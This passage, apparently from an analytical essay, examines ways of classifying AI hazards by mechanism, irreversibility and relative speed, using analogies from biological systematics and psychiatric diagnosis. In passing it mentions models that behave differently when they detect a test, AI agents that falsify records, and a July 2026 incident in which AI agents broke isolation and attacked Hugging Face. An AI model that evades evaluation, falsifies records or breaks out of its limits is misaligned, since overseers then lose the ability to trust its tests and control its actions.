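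Suppose a company would gain 10 by releasing a model, but the release has a 20% chance of causing harm. Waiting costs 4 and reveals whether the harm would occur. A company that waits will release the model only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4. If the company can repair the harm for 20, releasing at once is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. If the harm is permanent and costs 100, releasing at once is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10.

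| | Harm repairable for 20 | Permanent harm costing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 6 | −10 |
| Wait, then decide | 4 | 4 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Option value, before the cost of waiting | 2 | 8 |

The loss from waiting is 4, so waiting is a good idea when the option value is 8 but not when it is 2. In both cases, never releasing the model is worth less than waiting, so option value is not an argument for a permanent ban.

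The two harms in the table differ in size as well as in permanence, and a repairable harm of 100 would also make an immediate release worth −10. Holding the potential harm at 100 and varying the company's ability to withdraw the model isolates the effect of reversibility. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company might withdraw it at the first sign of trouble and limit the harm to 20. An immediate release is then worth 6 again, ignoring any lost income. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, copies will remain in circulation and the full harm of 100 can follow. The same capability can therefore be a reversible or an irreversible hazard, depending on how the company releases it.

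Irreversibility also varies a lot within a subject area. In cyber, a company with good backups could once recover from most ransomware, but Kutscher describes gangs that now delete the backups and attack the systems used to restore data. The victim then has to pay or rebuild. In biology, a manufacturer can recall a contaminated batch of medicine, but nobody can recall a pathogen that spreads from person to person. In persuasion, a newspaper can correct a false story, but the correction can't undo an election that the story has already decided.

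In each case, the countermeasure is to preserve a way to reverse the harm, or to delay the step that would make it irreversible. Kutscher recommends storing backups where nobody can alter them, separately from the company's main login system. A company releasing an AI model could start with a small group of users and publish the weights last, if at all.

### What "irreversible" can mean

"Irreversible" is hard to define because, in one sense, every loss is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon forever. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how narrowly people describe it. For example, a government can demolish a highway, but it cannot change the fact that the highway occupied the land in May.

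Sunstein distinguishes several meanings of irreversibility. One is that restoring the previous state is impossible or extremely difficult. In this sense, irreversibility is a matter of degree and one aspect of how serious a loss is, so a trivial loss, such as that of a wisdom tooth, needs no special principle even though it is permanent. Economists usually mean a sunk cost, an expense that nobody can recover, such as money spent on advertising. This meaning leads to option value.

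Another meaning of irreversibility comes from environmental ethics. People who mourn the loss of a species may mean that it was unique and that money is the wrong measure of its value. The worked example ignores this by giving the permanent harm a price of 100. According to Sunstein, this meaning offers a different way of thinking about what is at stake but does not imply any particular level of caution. An analyst who uses "irreversible" as a category should specify which meaning is intended, since a sunk cost of £1 million and the extinction of a species call for very different decisions.

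This category is hardest to apply when both acting and waiting can cause irreversible harm. Sunstein uses climate change as an example. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which favours cutting emissions early. But cutting emissions requires irrecoverable investments and may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. In AI, a company might hold back a model that finds software flaws because criminals could misuse it. Meanwhile, people who could have used the model to protect themselves may suffer attacks, and some of their losses will be permanent too. If the harm from waiting in the example consists entirely of such losses, never releasing the model would cause at least as much harm, so the choice is between releasing it and waiting. With a permanent harm of 100 from release, waiting is better only while the losses it causes are below 18.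 Knowing that the harm from release is irreversible doesn't show whether those losses are above or below that figure.

For delay to have option value, the company must also learn something while it waits. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a separate requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In Fisher's model, information arrives as time passes, but with some AI risks it may arrive only when people use the AI system. OpenAI prefers to look for manipulation by monitoring models after release. If testing before release reveals little about this risk, delay has little option value, and a small, reversible release might be a better way to learn.

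### Relative speed

Relative speed is how fast harm grows compared with the time people need to detect it and respond. If the harm doubles every d days and an effective response takes T days, then before the response takes hold the harm grows by a factor of

2^(T/d).

If a response takes 14 days, a harm that doubles every 3.5 days grows by a factor of 2^4 = 16 in that time, and one that doubles every day grows by a factor of 2^14 = 16,384. If both start at the same size, the faster-growing harm ends up 1,024 times as large, although it doubles only 3.5 times as often.

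The growth depends only on the ratio T/d, so it can be reduced by shortening T or lengthening d. For the harm that doubles daily, responding in 7 days instead of 14 cuts the growth from 16,384 times to 128 times. Slowing the harm so that it doubles every two days has the same effect. A company hit by a computer worm can shorten T by letting software disconnect infected machines without waiting for a manager, and it can lengthen d by restricting which machines can connect to each other. In an epidemic, rapid testing shortens T, and reducing contact between people lengthens d. When a false rumour spreads that a bank is collapsing, the bank can shorten T by having a rebuttal ready, and a messaging app can lengthen d by limiting how many people each user can forward the rumour to.

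Exponential growth stops when there are no more victims to reach. A worm that begins on 100 machines and grows 16,384-fold would reach about 1.6 million, but if only 50,000 machines have the flaw it exploits, it will stop there. Some fast harms do not grow by doubling. For example, criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which carries out the ransomware attack. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. In such cases an analyst has to compare the time the attack takes directly with T.

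### How fast attackers and defenders move

Software flaws are one of the few hazards for which people measure the speed of both the harm and the response. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, which means that in 2025 attackers started, on average, about a week before the patch was released.

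Defenders have become slower by at least one measure. In its 2026 report on more than 13,000 organisations, Verizon found that the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38%. The credit-rating company Moody's, using different data, found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, notes that Moody's data were from February 2026, so both exploitation and patching may have changed since then.

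If the number of victims of some flaw doubled every week, the extra 11 days in Verizon's figures would roughly triple that number. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that all organisations respond at once. They patch at different times, and each one that does removes some potential victims.

Another reason these figures cannot simply go into the formula is that patching speed helps only against some attacks. Before a patch exists, an organisation can monitor its network or switch off the vulnerable software, but it has nothing to install. Once a patch is out, installing it quickly makes a large difference. The recent increase in exploited flaws seems to involve attacks where a patch is already available. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, and they attributed the rise to attackers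 quickly weaponising high-risk flaws rather than to a flood of zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, adds that monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which leaves defenders with much more to patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

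Time to exploitation describes only the flaws that attackers exploit, and they don't exploit most flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that, as of July 2026, attackers had exploited just 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck said that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than it helped them attack. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures. The speed of exploitation is therefore a good reason to patch exploited flaws sooner, but speed alone is little help in predicting which flaws attackers will choose.

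A slow harm that nobody notices is the hard case for this category. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days before victims discovered espionage intrusions, and nearly 400 days for some intrusions that used a tool called BRICKSTORM. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by then they cannot tell how the intruder got in. If the damage from such an intrusion doubles every 60 days and the victim takes 400 days to respond, the damage grows about 100-fold. A worm that doubles every day grows only 16-fold if it sets off alarms and the victim contains it in four days.

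By the definition above, the intrusion has the higher relative speed, even though most people would call it slow. An analyst who sorted hazards by absolute speed would put them in the wrong order. The case also casts some doubt on Google DeepMind's view that manipulation is less urgent because its harm builds up slowly, since slow growth is reassuring only if somebody would notice it in time.

T is hardest to estimate for these harms. People can measure the time from the first alarm to the fix, but they learn how long detection took only after detecting the harm.

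### Is "mechanism" the right word?

The three groupings are different types of thing. Information asymmetry is a causal condition. If the bank's customers could instantly verify every message, the fraud would fail. Irreversibility is a property of an outcome, and very different processes can lead to irreversible outcomes. Relative speed is the ratio of the speed of the harm to the speed of the people trying to stop it.

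Information asymmetry, irreversibility and speed are not mechanisms in the sense of organised parts and activities that produce an outcome. Information asymmetry comes closest, because an analyst can often add the missing activities. In the market for used cars, the price falls, owners of better cars withdraw, the average quality drops, and the price falls again. Economists call this mechanism adverse selection, and information asymmetry is one of its starting conditions. The same asymmetry could instead lead to carelessness, as it did in the British banks, so naming the condition does not identify the mechanism.

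Speed has a weaker claim to being a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver count the rate and duration of activities as part of how a mechanism is organised, and the doubling time d fits that description. But T depends mainly on the defenders, so relative speed can change while the process that causes the harm stays the same. The same outbreak can be too fast for a country with few laboratories but manageable for one that tests everyone within a day. Irreversibility also depends on the defenders, since better backups make the same ransomware attack less permanent. Grouping risks by speed or irreversibility is therefore awkward for a company that wants to fix its thresholds years in advance, but it is more informative about the present danger than a label that doesn't change with the defences.

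"Mechanisms and risk attributes" would therefore be a more accurate name for a scheme that included all three. Speed and irreversibility directly affect the size of the loss, so an analyst has reason to use them to forecast severity even when choosing safeguards by mechanism.

### How the three combine

Speed and irreversibility multiply each other's effects. If the initial loss is h and people never recover a share u of the total, the lasting loss is

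h × 2^(T/d) × u.

Information asymmetry increases T, because deception delays detection. In a hypothetical version of the bank fraud, the initial loss is £10,000 and losses double every 3.5 days. At first the bank stops the fraud in 14 days and recovers 75% of the money. The gang then sends more convincing messages, so the bank takes a week longer to notice. The gang also moves the money faster, which cuts the recovered share to 25%.

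| | Bank recovers 75% | Bank recovers 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank stops the fraud in 14 days | £40,000 | £120,000 |
| Bank stops the fraud in 21 days | £160,000 | £480,000 |

The late detection alone would make the lasting loss four times as large, the poorer recovery alone would make it three times as large, and together they make it twelve times as large. A company that scored each feature separately and added up the increases would expect a loss of £240,000, half the true figure. Sorting each hazard into only one of the three groups would lose even more information, because it would hide the combination of features that makes this fraud so expensive.

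Information asymmetry can also make waiting worthless. The earlier release example assumed that waiting reveals for certain whether the harm would occur. Suppose instead that the company's test never raises a false alarm but misses half of the dangerous models, perhaps because a model behaves differently when it can detect the test. The chance of harm then falls only from 20% to about 11% after the model passes. If the harm is permanent and amounts to a loss of 100, releasing the model is worth 10 − 11, or about −1. The company should therefore hold the model back whether it passes or fails, and it has lost 4 by running a test that could not change its decision. If the test missed only one dangerous model in ten, waiting would still be worth about 2. A company that delays a release to run tests needs to know how often a dangerous model would pass them.

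## What biologists learned from classifying organisms

Hazards that all spread fast, or that all depend on information asymmetry, may have little else in common. Biologists face the same problem with animals that look alike but descend from different ancestors. Starting in the late 1950s, they argued for decades about whether to classify organisms by resemblance, by ancestry or by a mixture of the two. Historians often call this dispute the Systematics Wars, after systematics, the study of the diversity of living things and how they are related.

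Biologists who classified organisms used to rely mostly on their own judgement about which similarities mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) describes how two new schools, phenetics and cladistics, tried to replace that judgement with explicit methods. Defenders of the older practice then had to spell out the theory behind it, which they called evolutionary systematics or evolutionary taxonomy.

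### Three ways to place a crocodile

Pheneticists grouped organisms by overall similarity. Their founding textbook, by Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath, appeared in 1963. A pheneticist records as many traits as possible, usually gives each the same weight, calculates how similar each pair of organisms is, and puts the most similar ones together. A simple measure of similarity is

S = m / n,

where n is the number of traits and m is the number on which two organisms match. Six traits are enough to illustrate the method.

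| Trait | Crocodile | Lizard | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales over most of the body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feathers | No | No | Yes |
| Walks on four legs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warm-blooded | No | No | Yes |
| Teeth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heart with four chambers | Yes | No | Yes |

The crocodile matches the lizard on five of six traits (S = 0.83) and the bird on only one (S = 0.17), so a pheneticist with these data would group the crocodile with the lizard. Real studies used far more traits, but the choice of traits could still affect the result. Scales and feathers both describe the skin, for example, so this table counts the skin twice. A biologist who recorded mainly features of the heart and skeleton might put the crocodile closer to the bird.

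Pheneticists accepted that organisms had ancestors but doubted that anyone could know the ancestry well enough to base a classification on it. They wanted a repeatable procedure, and two pheneticists who apply the same formula to the same table of traits will get the same groups. A sceptic about mechanism categories can make a similar case, since premise 4 of the argument for those categories requires people to identify a hazard's mechanism before any harm has occurred.

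Cladists held that ancestry was the only sound basis for classification. Their founder, the German entomologist Willi Hennig, judged how closely two organisms were related by how recently they shared an ancestor. Cladists thought every group above species should be a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. They identify a clade by looking for shared traits that first evolved in its common ancestor. All mammals have mammary glands, and birds and lizards lack them, so the glands probably evolved after the ancestors of mammals split from those of birds and lizards. Mammals, birds and lizards all develop inside a membrane called an amniotic sac, which frogs lack. The sac is therefore evidence that the three groups belong together, but it doesn't show which two are most closely related.

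In the same way, crocodiles and lizards both kept their four walking legs from distant ancestors they share with birds, so the legs are no evidence that crocodiles are closer to lizards than to birds. Fossils and DNA indicate that crocodiles are closer to birds, so a cladist puts those two in a clade that leaves lizards out. The everyday group "reptiles" is not a clade, because it includes crocodiles and lizards but not birds. A cladist must either count birds as reptiles or stop using the group. Cladists also count birds as dinosaurs, because birds descended from dinosaurs.

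Critics called this method circular, because cladists use traits to infer the family tree and then use the tree to decide which traits are inherited. Cladists can answer that each new trait might contradict the tree and force them to redraw it. Analysts who sort AI hazards by mechanism need a similar safeguard. If they infer a hazard's mechanism from the countermeasure that stopped it, only new cases can show whether the mechanism predicts which countermeasures work.

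Evolutionary taxonomists classified organisms by both ancestry and how much a lineage had changed. Ernst Mayr, their best-known advocate, agreed that crocodiles were more closely related to birds than to lizards. He still classified crocodiles as reptiles, because birds had acquired so many adaptations of their own that he thought they deserved a separate group of equal rank. This approach keeps the familiar categories, but someone has to decide how much change justifies a separate group. *Principles of Systematics*, a set of lecture notes from Memorial University, describes reptiles as the scaly animals left over after biologists removed the feathery birds and the hairy mammals, and asks why nobody removed the "finny" ichthyosaurs, which were extinct marine reptiles.

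| School | What puts organisms in one group | Where the crocodile goes |
|---|---|---|
| Phenetics | Overall similarity | With lizards, if most of the recorded traits are external |
| Cladistics | A common ancestor, with all its descendants included | With birds |
| Evolutionary taxonomy | Common ancestry and amount of change | With lizards, while birds get their own group |

### Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins

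Biologists call a trait homologous in two species if both inherited it from a common ancestor. They call it analogous if the similarity arose another way, usually through convergent evolution, in which separate lineages adapt to similar conditions.

Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins all have a streamlined body, a fin on the back and a powerful tail, although sharks are fish, ichthyosaurs descended from land reptiles, and dolphins descended from land mammals. Anyone who judged by shape would get much of the anatomy wrong and might expect a dolphin to have gills. Ancestry is a better guide here, because dolphins breathe air, feed their young on milk and have three small bones in the middle ear, as mice and other mammals do.

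Shape is nevertheless a good guide to how sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins swim. Water resists all three bodies in much the same way, and the fastest swimmers among them hold the front of the body fairly stiff and push with the tail. An engineer estimating the drag on an ichthyosaur would learn more from a dolphin than from a lizard, though the lizard is the closer relative. Ancestry still explains why dolphins beat their tails up and down, as a running mammal's spine bends, while sharks and ichthyosaurs sweep theirs from side to side.

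Whether a trait is homologous can depend on how biologists describe it. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs inherited the limb bones in their front flippers from a common four-legged ancestor, so the flippers are homologous as forelimbs. They are analogous as flippers, because that ancestor had none. Craver found that classifying mechanisms also depends on the level of description, but for these flippers the animals' evolutionary history determines a definite answer at each level.

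Analogous hazards can share a safeguard too. An independent source of information helps against both the bank fraud and AI agents that falsify records. An analyst can use that similarity without knowing whether the two hazards have a deeper connection, just as the engineer can use the dolphin.

### One purpose or many

The British botanist John Gilmour offered a way to understand such cases in *Taxonomy and Philosophy* (1940), before the three schools began their dispute. He distinguished general-purpose from special-purpose classifications. A general-purpose classification groups things that have many attributes in common, so it supports many generalisations, including some its makers never had in mind. A special-purpose classification relies on a few attributes chosen for a particular task. For example, a gardener's list of plants that survive frost is useful for deciding what to leave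 outdoors in winter, but nearly useless for predicting which plants are poisonous. Gilmour saw the difference as a matter of degree.

Pheneticists took up Gilmour's idea and argued that overall similarity gives the best general-purpose classification because it uses so many traits. Cladists could reply that organisms inherit nearly all their traits, so ancestry should support generalisations even about traits that nobody has measured. Neither argument rules out special-purpose classifications. Gnoli (2025), in *Is an all-purpose classification possible?*, gives the example of rice and bamboo, which different disciplines group differently. Botanists put both among the grasses, whereas a builder has more use for a category that includes bamboo and timber. Gnoli still argues that an all-purpose classification is possible.

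Mechanism categories for AI risks could serve one purpose or several, and the evidence they need depends on which. If a bank groups frauds by whether a one-day delay on payments would stop them, it only has to show that the delay works across the group. A company that wanted to replace its domain labels would need mechanism categories that also help it forecast severity, choose tests and find the right experts. The argument for mechanism categories does not establish that they could do all of this.

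### How the dispute ended

The philosopher David Hull wrote the best-known history of the dispute, *Science as a Process* (1988). He attended the biologists' meetings and refereed their papers, studying first the pheneticists at the University of Kansas and later the cladists as well. He wanted to know how far reason and evidence decide scientific disputes and how far power and prestige do, and he expected both to matter. He compared scientific change to natural selection. Scientists compete for credit, and an idea survives if others build on it, so a school's success depends on its recruits and allies as well as its arguments.

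The cladist James Farris, who had taken part in the conflict, disputed this history. In *Processed science* (2018), he charged that the book was "heavily fictionalized" and that Hull routinely suppressed or modified information unfavourable to the pheneticists. Farris was hardly neutral, but Hull's closeness to the biologists could have biased his account too.

The cladists largely won the argument over naming groups, and biologists today nearly always require a group above the level of species to be a clade. They won less completely on methods, since some phenetic techniques survive as quick ways to build approximate family trees. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein suggests that the quarrel over classification became less important. This was partly because molecular data and cheaper computing had made the family tree much easier to work out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,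 Felsenstein jokingly named an "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much school" for biologists who draw their conclusions directly from the tree and care little which groups receive names. Kranke (2024), in *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic…*, argues that the study of family trees from molecules did not grow out of systematics, and that its rise overshadowed the conflict over classification.

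New evidence therefore did much to answer the pheneticists' doubt that anyone could know ancestry well enough. No comparable evidence yet reveals the mechanism of an AI hazard in advance. A company could still partly follow the example of Felsenstein's biologists by keeping a causal description of each hazard and using it to choose safeguards. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, safety staff could address the impossible tasks and the failed isolation without first agreeing on a label for the incident. Companies would still need categories for their capability thresholds, because a threshold must apply to models that have not yet caused an incident.

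### What ancestry predicts

Conservationists cannot save every threatened species, and many want to save species that differ widely in what they do. They often have a family tree but lack data on what each species does. Some therefore choose species from widely separated branches, hoping that distant relatives also differ in their traits. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, called this hope the "phylogenetic gambit" and tested it on 4,616 species of mammals, 9,993 of birds and 1,536 of tropical fish.

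They measured phylogenetic diversity as the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the tree. They measured functional diversity using ecological traits, which for mammals and birds were diet, body mass, time of day when active and feeding height. Each species is a point in a space whose dimensions summarise the traits, and the functional diversity of a set is the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses its points.

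The researchers divided the species into pools, either by family or by the region where they live. From each pool they picked sets of different sizes in three ways: at random, to maximise phylogenetic diversity, and to maximise functional diversity directly. They then scored ancestry as a stand-in for function by averaging the following ratio over the different set sizes:

(F_ancestry − F_random) / (F_best − F_random),

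where each F is the functional diversity of the sets picked in that way. A score of 100% means that choosing by ancestry does as well as choosing by function, 0% means that it does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse.

The average score was 18%. Mazel and colleagues describe this as 18% more functional diversity than random choice, but by their formula it is 18% of the possible improvement over random choice. If random sets had a functional diversity of 50 and the best sets had 80, a score of 18% would mean that sets chosen by ancestry had 55.4, about 11% more than the random sets.

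Scores for individual pools ranged from −85% to 92%, and 88% of them were positive. Those scores compare the average for 1,000 sets chosen by ancestry with the average for 1,000 random sets, but a conservationist chooses only once. When the researchers compared individual sets, the one chosen by ancestry had more functional diversity than the random one 64% of the time.

Some of the failures have simple explanations. In southern Africa, the hyena lives alongside a close relative, the aardwolf, which eats termites. Someone who maximises phylogenetic diversity will tend to pick only one of them, and may leave out the hyena, a large scavenger with unusual traits. In New Guinea, many bats diverged long ago but still have similar traits, so they add much phylogenetic diversity but little functional diversity. Surprisingly, ancestry was not much more useful where close relatives tended to have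 similar traits, as the correlation between that tendency and the score was only 0.17.

This result is compatible with the idea that findings carry over between relatives. A biologist who finds fur on a new species can still expect it to have mammary glands. Mazel and colleagues tested whether a set of species with varied ancestors also has varied traits, and they used only a few traits that ecologists often record. But their result is a warning for anyone who plans to test AI models on hazards with different mechanisms and hopes to cover the full range of severity. Frauds with identical steps can differ greatly in size, so a sample with one fraud per mechanism could easily include a small one and miss a large one, as the conservationist misses the hyena.

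Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019), in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity*, object that the test misrepresents the purpose of phylogenetic diversity, a measure that one of them, Daniel Faith, had proposed in 1992. In their view, it represents the evolutionary features of species in general, including ones that might be valuable to people in future, and functional traits are only some of these. Mazel and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They accepted that the tree might capture unmeasured traits, but pointed out that nobody can test this without data on those traits, so it is risky to assume. The objection is a fair defence of using ancestry to keep future options open, but it doesn't make ancestry a more reliable guide to the traits in the test.

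Other ecologists use both measures. *Ecosystem Functions across Trophic Levels Are Linked to Functional and Phylogenetic Diversity* examined communities of zooplankton, tiny animals that drift in water. After a published *Correction*, it reports that the number of species, their phylogenetic diversity and their functional diversity all helped explain the total mass of zooplankton. However, the number of species explained nothing beyond what the other two measures explained.

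*Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions* gives a practical reason for combining them. Its researchers had to estimate missing trait values, which made functional diversity less certain. Phylogenetic diversity did not depend on those estimates, but they considered it "only a loose proxy for functioning". AI companies face a similar choice. They can usually see easily that a hazard involves biology, but that may not tell them much about how to stop it. Knowing the mechanism would help more, but they may have to guess at it.

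### Risks without a family tree

The cladists' success is weak support for sorting AI risks by mechanism. Cladists stopped sorting organisms by appearance and started sorting them by an underlying cause, but that cause was ancestry, which is a different sort of cause from a mechanism. Crocodiles and birds belong together because of their history, although their bodies now work very differently. Ecological groups are a better precedent, because sorting hazards by how the harm comes about is closer to what ecologists do when they group bees, hummingbirds and some bats as pollinators. That category helps to predict what will happen to flowers if the animals disappear, but not which diseases the animals will catch.

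A family tree can settle disputes about how animals are related, but not disputes about ecological groups. Whether crocodiles are more closely related to birds or to lizards has one right answer, however people plan to use it, because an animal species inherits nearly all its traits through a single line of ancestors. The bank fraud depends on stolen customer records, language models that write convincing messages, and instant payments, which all have separate histories. None of them is the fraud's ancestor in the way that one species is the ancestor of another.

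Researchers have used the methods for building family trees of species to reconstruct the history of languages and to trace how the cells of a single body are related. The methods suit things that are copied with small changes, including some AI models. Developers often make several models by further training one base model in different ways, and the resulting models may all inherit a weakness from it. A safety team that finds a way around one model's safeguards therefore has reason to check the related models first. Perhaps shared training origins could serve the same purpose as descent does in biology.

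Researchers could build a family tree of AI models more easily than one of hazards. But that tree would put a model's hacking ability and its knowledge of pathogens in the same place, although they call for different safeguards. Models can also inherit from several sources at once, since developers sometimes train a new model on the outputs of older ones, and rival companies use much of the same text from the web. Two models could therefore share a flaw even though neither descends from the other.

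Classifying hazards by their origins in training would be more useful if the same training produced several abilities or tendencies in a model. Suppose that training a model to be persistent at programming also makes it more willing to get around restrictions. The hacking skill and the disregard for limits in the July 2026 attack would then have a common origin, and a test for one would help to predict the other. Anthropic made a similar inference when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Experiments on the models are needed to find out whether such links are common. A change in training could also break a link from one model to the next, whereas mammals have kept their mammary glands and three ear bones together for well over 100 million years.

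## What psychiatry learned from classifying by symptoms

Biologists could eventually use DNA to tell which resemblances came from common ancestry. Psychiatrists have nothing comparable for most mental disorders and still classify them mainly by symptoms. They adopted this method deliberately and have spent more than forty years measuring how well it works. Companies that classify AI risks face a similar difficulty, because they have to label hazards before anyone knows exactly how the harm would occur.

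### Why DSM-III left out causes

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the standard reference for psychiatric diagnosis in the United States and for much research elsewhere. Some definitions in its early editions included theories about causes. The second edition (1968) defined depressive neurosis as an excessive reaction to an inner conflict or to an event such as a loss. Two psychiatrists could agree that a patient was deeply sad and still give different diagnoses if only one attributed the sadness to an inner conflict.

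The third edition, DSM-III (1980), replaced most of these theories with explicit criteria. A diagnosis of major depression now required low mood or loss of interest for at least two weeks, plus a minimum number of other symptoms, such as poor sleep and fatigue. Psychiatric News' *Meta-Structure in DSM-5 Process* (2011) presents the criteria as a response to a pressing problem in the 1970s, when clinicians disagreed too often about the same patient's diagnosis.

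DSM-III left out causes because psychiatrists could not agree on them. In *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes the committee planning the next edition, which recalls "several conflicting hypotheses about causal mechanisms of mental illness" and little data for choosing between them. With DSM-III, a psychoanalyst and a psychiatrist who suspected faulty brain chemistry could use the same checklist. Similarly, analysts who disagree about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face can still agree that the agents broke in.

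### How often clinicians agree

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of cases that two people put in the same category, but luck can make that percentage high. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 36% of patients at random, they would both say yes for 13% of patients and both say no for 41%, so they would agree on 54%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

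where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means that the clinicians did no better than chance.

Before the fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013, researchers tested its criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods and without knowing any previous diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports kappas for 23 diagnoses. Fourteen were 0.40 or higher, which the researchers called good or very good. Six were between 0.20 and 0.39, and three were below 0.20.

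Major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, had a kappa of only 0.28 when the researchers pooled four sites, and the individual sites ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. Generalised anxiety disorder, which is persistent and excessive worry, had a kappa of 0.20 at the one site with enough patients for a usable estimate. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had a much higher kappa of 0.67.

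These numbers are easier to interpret when converted into the chance that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis. The researchers used a version of kappa that treats the two clinicians as interchangeable, so if clinicians diagnose a share p of patients with a disorder, that chance is p + κ(1 − p).

| Diagnosis and site | Share of patients diagnosed | Kappa | Chance that a second clinician confirms it |
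|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, Houston | 42% | 0.69 | 82% |
| Major depression, Houston | 36% | 0.25 | 52% |
| Generalised anxiety, Philadelphia | 20% | 0.20 | 36% |
| Borderline personality disorder, Toronto | 4% | 0.75 | 76% |
| Borderline personality disorder, Houston | 8% | 0.34 | 39% |

If one clinician in Houston diagnosed a patient with major depression, there was only about an even chance that another would too. The criteria only partly explain such results. Clinicians in Toronto and Houston used the same definition of borderline personality disorder, yet kappa, which measures agreement between clinicians beyond chance, differed widely between the two cities.

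Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* defends the trials by noting that the criteria for major depression and generalised anxiety had hardly changed since the previous edition. Researchers had tested that edition on carefully screened patients, whereas the new trials took patients as they came, including those with several disorders or an unclear presentation. On this view, the low kappas more accurately reflect how reliable the diagnoses are in ordinary practice. This is a reasonable defence of the trials, but it gives little reason to trust the diagnoses.

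Clinicians agree more when they all ask the same questions. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of standardised interviews and found an average kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for substance use disorders, with large differences between studies. The comparison with the field trials is loose, because the patients differed as well as the interviews. But it suggests that if every analyst worked from the same tidy description of a hazard, a test of AI risk categories could overstate how well analysts would agree in a company, where they would have to gather the facts themselves.

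Including a cause in a definition helps only if clinicians can establish that the cause was present and that it produced the symptoms. The definitions of PTSD and substance use both mention a cause, either a traumatic event or a drug, but the field trials don't really support this as the explanation for their better results. Alcohol use disorder had a kappa of 0.40 and mild traumatic brain injury only 0.36, although each has an obvious external cause.

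### Reliable, valid and useful

Clinicians could agree perfectly about a category that has no medical value. The researchers who ran the field trials give the example of fever. Two doctors with thermometers will agree about who has one, but feverish patients have many different diseases. A diagnosis also needs validity. One measurable kind is predictive validity, the degree to which knowing a case's category improves forecasts about that case. If half of all patients recover within a year but 70% of those with a particular diagnosis do, the diagnosis has predictive validity for recovery. It would have none if half of them recovered.

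Poor reliability limits predictive validity, because forecasts are less accurate when clinicians put many patients in the wrong group. Suppose a perfectly reliable diagnosis would have a correlation of 0.6 with recovery. If the actual diagnosis has a kappa of 0.28 and clinicians' errors are random, the observed correlation falls to about 0.6 × √0.28, or 0.32. Mechanism categories for AI hazards would also predict less accurately if analysts often misidentified the mechanism.

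Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed the classic tests of a diagnosis in 1970:

- **Clinical description:** Patients have a recognisable pattern of symptoms and background features, such as age at onset.
- **Laboratory studies:** Physical or psychological tests give similar results across patients.
- **Exclusion of other disorders:** The criteria keep out patients who have a different illness.
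- **Follow-up:** Patients have a similar course, and few turn out later to have had something else.
- **Family studies:** The same disorder is commoner among the patients' close relatives.

Robins and Guze applied the tests to schizophrenia. Follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good outlook from those with a poor one, and Robins and Guze concluded that the first group had a different illness, not mild schizophrenia. They did so without knowing what caused either illness. Later researchers added response to treatment as another test. Researchers who write DSM-style catalogues of AI faults, as some have, could apply versions of the same tests, perhaps studying related models instead of relatives.

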